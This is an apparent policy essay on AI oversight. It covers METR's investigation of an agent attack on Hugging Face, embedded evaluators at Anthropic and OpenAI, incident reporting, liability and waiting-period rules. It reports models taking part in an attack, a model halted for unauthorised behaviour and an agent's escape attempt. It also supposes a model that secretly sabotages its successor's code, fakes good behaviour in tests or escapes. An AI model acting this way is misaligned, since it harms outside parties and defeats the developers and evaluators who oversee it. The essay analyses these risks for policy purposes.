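According to The Decoder, METR has said that investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents to do a thorough investigation. Wijk and colleagues could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal model that accounted for about 90% of the larger set of records, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Most of the records lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

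The agreement covered seven questions but left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Another developer would most want answers to these questions before training a similar model. They are also among the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI, but they involve trade secrets too, so we can't tell which concern kept them out.

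OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public. For example, it allowed the investigators to print 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while their private report to OpenAI had more than 100. The investigators were free to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation, and they said it had not.

The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, a problem that full access would not have solved. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, and the agents made mistakes. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

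Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that, while working, they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. This affected some of their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. The risk of embarrassing a company can therefore soften a report even when the investigators are independent and the company is cooperating. ChatGPT users who post screenshots of its failures don't have this concern, because they don't need an invitation from OpenAI.

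### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within an AI company and has ongoing access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit such evaluators to Anthropic. Altman followed on 12 September, promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people across the field. In this case a scandal pushed a company to promise more openness, whereas the objection from embarrassment predicts that it would become less open.

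The negotiations that followed are more consistent with the objection. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

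A week later Anthropic reached terms with METR that come fairly close to its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

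| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | That one run, on agreed terms | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
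| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Six people for four months, with pre-approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, with selected models | Nothing about models that are only internal |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models as they train | "Deep access", not defined further | Some lessons, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

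Critics quickly compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thought staff interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

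Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. The criticism is mostly fair. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the company picked credible partners for valuable work, but that none of them will check whether it follows its own safety commitments, which was supposed to be an embedded evaluator's main job.

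Some of the terms limit OpenAI's ability to hide embarrassing findings. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, but they wouldn't learn enough to help anyone else prevent the same failure.

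Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers disputed this, and Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an OpenAI employee who read about the firings might well become more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

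Evaluators' independence can be a problem at Anthropic too. Its first announced evaluator was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

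For the developer, embedded evaluators may be better than public release at finding certain faults. They can study a model during training, before it has hurt anyone, and look for deception that a customer would never notice. But they are a much worse substitute for the public's own experience, because they mostly look for dangers that experts already worry about, such as models that deceive their developers or help make weapons. None of the assessments at OpenAI covers what happens to lonely people who talk to a model every night for months, and a few dozen evaluators would be unlikely to discover it by chance.

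The arrangements are also short. Apollo's lasts four months. Transluce's lasts six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it with another of about eight weeks in early 2027. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has the same reason to be tactful that Wijk and colleagues admitted having in August.

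## Rules meant to keep the feedback from public use

If penalties lead developers to hide failures, a government can change the penalties or make hiding less rewarding. Embedded evaluators already make hiding harder, but companies negotiate the terms of the evaluators' access. A law could also cover developers that would never admit evaluators voluntarily.

In the earlier calculation, public release was worth *B* − *q*(*h* + *V*) to a company, and internal use was worth *b* − *r* × *s*(*k* + *V*). *B* and *b* are the gains from each choice, *q* and *r* are the chances of a serious failure, and *h* and *k* are the payments for harm. *V* is the visibility penalty, and *s* is the chance that outsiders learn of an internal failure. With *b* at 85 and *V* at 50, the company in the example kept its model internal because internal use was worth 81.5 and release was worth 80. With values this close,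 a modest rule could reverse the decision, but a badly designed one could just as easily give the company more reason to hide.

### Protected reporting

Protected reporting lowers *V* for companies that admit a failure. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA, the US space agency, has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send it confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the fine or licence suspension. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA can't punish anyone, so pilots can confide in it more easily than in the regulator.

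Trout and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI, in which companies could voluntarily send anonymised reports to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They would make disclosure compulsory for severe incidents, as US securities rules do for serious cyberattacks. They also cite a medical precedent, the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from malpractice cases and used it to develop better practices. They say the project helped to sharply reduce deaths.

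Near misses are especially useful for learning about models that stay inside a company. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. It would leave out an agent's failed attempt to escape from a test. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers tell governments, independent experts and one another about near misses as well as actual harms. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, such as how a company trains its models.

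A safe harbour can be useful even if it removes only part of the penalty. In the earlier example, a company preferred not to test for a hidden fault because a failed repair would expose it to a scandal costing 150, on top of the compensation it owed. Testing cost 12 on average, while doing nothing cost 10. The scandal had a 4% chance of happening, so testing would be cheaper than doing nothing if the scandal cost less than 100. If 60 of the 150 came from fines, waiving the fines would be enough. If only 40 came from fines, the company would still avoid testing unless the report also stayed out of the newspapers.

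Kolt and colleagues would also give companies an incentive to report through a principle of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information would receive it from the others. In the earlier example with four developers, each report reduced the reporting company's payoff by 10 and raised each of the other three companies' payoffs by 6, so every company preferred silence. Under reciprocity, a silent company gets nothing. A company that reports still loses 10, but it gains 18 if all three rivals report and 12 if two do. If only one does, it gains 6, and silence is better again. So reciprocity can keep a reporting system going, but somebody has to persuade the first few companies to join.

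It also requires secrecy, because otherwise a company could read the reports without contributing any. Developers and a few experts would learn from one another's failures, while hospitals, schools and ordinary users would learn much less. Iterative deployment is supposed to help these institutions and users adapt too.

Protecting companies that report breaches can also make them careless. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and lowers the chance of a breach by ten percentage points. If a breach carries a fine of 60, the precaution saves the company an average of 6 in fines, so the company takes it. If reporting the breach cancels the fine, the precaution saves only a tenth of the compensation the company would owe, which may be less than 5. Pilots have another reason to be careful because they are on board the aircraft, but an AI developer's staff are rarely among the victims. A sensible safe harbour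 would therefore leave compensation in place and exclude reckless conduct, as aviation's does.

Anonymity is harder to copy. Thousands of pilots might have flown too low on a given day, but only a few companies could have had 1,200 agents running in a hacking test, so anyone in the field would guess whose report it was.

Confidential reporting also does little to encourage a company to release a model, because users can still publish screenshots of its failures. If confidential reporting removed the visibility penalty for internal failures and left the penalty for public ones at 50, internal use would be worth 84 instead of 81.5, and release would still be worth 80. The company's regulator might learn more, but the company would have slightly more reason to keep the model internal.

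Aviation's system avoids this problem by taking reports from individuals as well as organisations. If AI researchers could report to a body outside their company without losing their jobs, failures would be harder to hide. That would raise *s*, which would make internal use less attractive.

### Duties that cover internal use

Several laws are meant to raise *s* more directly, by making companies report on models they haven't released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, examines three sets of rules: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three call on frontier developers to plan how they will manage the risks of internal use, carry out the plan, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risks.

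Maheshwari and colleagues, who work on AI policy, wrote a guide to producing one report that would satisfy all three. They want a company to write a new report whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to explain in it why that use is safe. Some information, such as signs that an employee might misuse or steal a model, would go mainly to regulators in confidence. If Anthropic had sent such a report when it began using Mythos Preview internally, regulators would have received it weeks before the public announcement.

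Reporting failures to a regulator rather than the public can still change the company's decision. Suppose the regulator hears of every internal failure, while everyone else hears of only a quarter. If the regulator's reaction accounts for 20 of the visibility penalty of 50, the value of internal use falls from 81.5 to 78.5, and the company releases the model. The company keeps the model internal if the regulator's reaction accounts for less than 10. A duty to report therefore needs a regulator that can act on the reports.

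The same laws also make public release more burdensome. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the rules that could delay release. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before releasing a frontier model, covering its catastrophic risks, its test results and the role of outside evaluators. This applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models are trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York will require the same from the start of 2027. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, and its requirements include evaluations, risk mitigation and some cybersecurity.

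If such work reduces an option's value by 3 and is required only before release, the value of release in the example falls to 77 and the company's preference for internal use triples, from 1.5 to 4.5. If the work is required before internal use, both options lose 3 and the preference stays at 1.5. The laws cover internal use, so the account in AI Futures Notes is incomplete, but the concern it raises is justified wherever the laws require more work before release than before internal use.

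In a November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed doing the work earlier. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, he wants companies to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training or internal use as well as release. Companies would disclose serious incidents publicly but could share sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan. A company that had done all this before using a model internally would have less to do before releasing it.

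These duties have the same weakness as Shavell's disclosure rules, because a company that must report the internal failures it finds may look for fewer of them. Compulsory testing helps, but how much depends on the quality of the tests. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, they warned that Amodei's proposal could lead to "safety-washing", in which companies keep acting dangerously but with official approval.

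The reports also cover only catastrophes, so a regulator could read every one without learning that a chatbot flatters its users or gives bad medical advice.

Anthropic has lobbied for weaker rules than its chief executive's essay proposed. According to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, Politico revealed in October that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. The bill would have overridden state rules on incident reporting and outside evaluation. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Two days later, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state laws. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with many of the essay's proposals but said Anthropic now "has to be judged on the basis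 of its actions".

### Liability

Liability changes *h* and *k*, the payments for harm. AI Futures Notes raises the concern that new liability would delay public release without affecting internal deployment, on the grounds that internal use doesn't directly harm anyone. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample to that claim, but the concern still holds. Suppose a new law adds 10 to the compensation for any failure. The expected value of release falls by 2, because the model fails in public 20% of the time. The expected value of internal use falls by only 0.5, because outsiders learn of an internal failure only 5% of the time. The company's preference for internal use therefore doubles from 1.5 to 3.

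To avoid this, courts would have to add 40 to the compensation for an internal failure for every 10 they added for a public one. Alternatively, a reporting duty could ensure that people always found out when an internal model had harmed them, and both options would then lose 2. Stricter liability is therefore less likely to discourage public release if it comes with duties that make internal failures visible.

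Amodei thinks regulation shouldn't replace or weaken tort liability, the law under which people sue for injuries. Companies would pay for harm when they failed to take reasonable care, and complying with an AI safety law wouldn't by itself protect them. He also doesn't think liability would be enough without regulation.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because AI Futures Notes is criticising proposals for more liability, while Amodei wants to keep what exists. Developers already face existing liability when they release a model, so keeping it would not make release less attractive than it is now. Abolishing it would encourage release, but people injured by a chatbot would then bear the losses themselves, while everyone else benefited from the lessons.

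Amodei's version depends on fault, which can reward a company for knowing little about its own models. It could help if courts added a "malfunction doctrine" to negligence law, as Ramakrishnan recommends in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Product liability law already has a similar doctrine, which lets an injured person argue from the malfunction itself without identifying the precise defect. Under this change, victims would depend less on finding a damning test result in the company's files, so the company would gain less from never running the test.

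Ramakrishnan would also have courts award damages for some economic and emotional injuries when a model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. Breaking into someone's computers might qualify, even if the model was never public.

The case against expanding liability is that it could slow useful work. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software makers have largely escaped tort suits, because most tort law concerns physical harm and lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in writing software. It warns that losing this protection could bring two decades of innovation to "a dramatic halt". That seems exaggerated for the leading AI developers, since even a few dozen large settlements would cost them only days of revenue. But a developer that can't tell which precautions would satisfy a court may decide it is safer not to release a model,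 and a small company can't absorb the cost of a mistake as easily as OpenAI can.

### Linking research to public release

AI Futures Notes favors restricting what a company can do with an unreleased model. It tentatively advises against delaying public release unless development and internal deployment slow down too.

The reasoning starts from the danger that an AI system takes over, either for its own ends or on behalf of a small group. A company uses a model internally to build a more capable one, releases the new model, and then uses that one to build the next. Even if the disaster came only after a release, a check just before release could be too late, because the released model's goals depend on the model that did the research. By then the new model might be able to fake good behaviour during the tests, influence the release decision or escape, and competition would push the company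 to release it anyway.

Delay also gives people outside the company less time to understand each advance, lets fewer of them use the best AI, and leaves safety researchers with weaker models to study. AI Futures Notes says release to selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release. It judges the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos to be low and says Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it.

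The post also includes arguments against public release. According to the post, delay would likely reduce misuse in the short run, but its effects over the next one to five years are unclear, and after that they would probably be bad. Another strategy is to keep public models permanently well behind internal ones, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. That would take discipline and cost a great deal of revenue, and society would be poorly prepared if public models later improved suddenly. The biggest drawback of release may be that rivals can use a public model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers.

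A footnote goes further for models that can do nearly all of AI research, saying companies should release them before using them for research internally. In December, Patel proposed a specific rule along these lines, under which no model could help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. He presented this as an amendment to Amodei's waiting period, which doesn't require a release.

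| Rule | Wait before a new model can help build its successor | Public release required | Work exempt from the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own practice | 14 days after training | No | Safety, security and alignment |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first, which an agency could extend | No | Safety work |
| Patel's amendment | At least 90 days of public use | Yes | None specified |
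| AI Futures Notes' footnote | Until release, with no fixed period | Yes | None specified |

The dates of Mythos show how much these rules differ. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February 2026 and released Fable 5, the version with safeguards, on 9 June. Counted from first internal use, Anthropic's 14 days would have ended on 10 March, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days between 25 April and 25 May. Patel would accept the release of Fable as the public release of Mythos, so his 90 days would have run from 9 June to 7 September. Anthropic would presumably have released Fable sooner if its research had depended on doing so, and the rule is meant to have that effect.

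In the calculation, Patel's rule lowers *b* for any model that stays internal. The model's usefulness for research had raised *b* from 60 to 85. Without that usefulness, internal use is worth 56.5, and the company releases the model unless the visibility penalty exceeds about 207, up from 40. If the company lost 10 in delayed research by waiting 90 days, the threshold would be 140, which is still high.

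*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing estimates from the leaked Situational Awareness letter that about a third of all Claude use is Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. More than 70% of the company's computing reportedly goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. If these figures are roughly right, few penalties would matter to Anthropic as much as losing the use of its best model for research.

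Amodei's waiting period gives a company much less reason to release a model, because the research has to wait whether or not the model is released. It still gives some reason, since for two or three months selling access may be the company's most profitable use of the model. Anthropic's 14 days are probably too short for that. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation at once, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

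Under Patel's rule, the 90 days begin only at release, so each extra week of safety work before release delays the successor by a week. Amodei's rule avoids this problem because a company can improve its safeguards during the waiting period without delaying its research any further. Patel wants companies to take the time they need to make a model honest and build safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, but his rule would penalise them for doing so. A minimum standard for release would help, though it would bring back the pre-release requirements that AI Futures Notes criticises.

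### Patel's premise

Patel's case depends on the claim that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. He compares a company that ignores this to someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. The comparison works if the danger comes from the model itself, but a model can also be dangerous because of what strangers would do with it.

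It would be reckless to release a model that does exactly what it is told and knows how to make a virus if strangers could easily get past its safeguards. The same model may be safe enough for a small team of vetted researchers to use in building its successor, because none of them wants a virus and the model won't act against their wishes.

A model could refuse every criminal request but secretly insert flaws into the code of the next model. The public could use it for 90 days without trouble, because customers don't ask a chatbot to train its successor. If it sabotaged only that kind of work, 10 million ordinary conversations would be no more likely to expose it than ten. AdamYedidia, who was otherwise largely persuaded by Patel, was also less convinced that a trouble-free public release would be strong evidence that a model was safe for building successors.

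As a concession, Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them to speed up their own research. That would protect a company's lead, but it would make this problem worse, because the public would never see the model do the work that the 90 days are supposed to make safer.

Patel's earlier point about monitors has the same limits. Catching help with a bioweapon and catching sabotage are similar tasks if both depend on reading the model's reasoning and noticing bad intentions. But screening questions about pathogens with a classifier is a different task from inspecting code for sabotage, and a company could be good at one and bad at the other.

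Whether the premise holds depends on why a company is withholding the model. Patel is right about cases like OpenAI's, which halted GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised behaviour, because a model that exceeds its instructions is at least as worrying in a research lab as in public. Anthropic attributed its November pause to weak misuse classifiers, and we can infer much less from that about whether its staff could safely use the models for research.

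A law could exempt models that are dangerous only because of misuse, but every company would then have a reason to claim that misuse was the only problem. Patel's better answer is that a company doesn't have to release the dangerous version. It could use Mythos for research as long as it made Fable, which has safeguards, available to the public. AI Futures Notes argues that refusals can reduce biological risks without hampering defenders much, though cybersecurity is harder because defenders need the same skills as attackers.

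This answer needs a rule about how similar the two versions have to be. Otherwise a company could start the 90 days by releasing a small, bland version of its best model. Regulators could require both versions to come from the same base model and compare their test scores, but safeguards are supposed to lower some of those scores.

Even if 90 days of public use can't prove that a model is safe for research, it could still reveal ordinary faults that its successor might inherit. It would also let people outside the company see what AI could do before the company used it to build something stronger. These are good reasons to prefer Patel's rule to a private wait of the same length, but they are more modest than his premise.

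### Speed and enforcement

A 90-day wait for each generation might also be too short or too long. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, called Amodei's proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The concern that the wait is too long comes from the fear of losing to China. Diario TI reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are sometimes six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each generation lost the full 90 days, two generations could use up a six-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

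Nobody outside Anthropic checks its 14-day rule, as far as its published plans show. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety research, which can begin at once, and what counts as research that makes models more capable. The same experiment could easily be both. A legal waiting period would require someone to log which jobs used the new model and judge what each job was for.

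Patel's rule is easier to check in one respect, because everyone can see when a model becomes public. But outsiders still couldn't see whether the company had started using the model for research early. According to thezvi, OpenAI's first outside assessments cover models during training and internal use, so assessors like these might be able to find out, provided their terms let them look.

Stricter proposals would better satisfy AI Futures Notes' condition that development slow along with release. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulations. During such a pause, a company would have no new models to withhold, though it might still be withholding older ones.

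Federal legislation on AI has mostly stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Amodei has promised to make passing his principles a top priority. At the end of November 2026, his waiting period had no bill text or sponsor.
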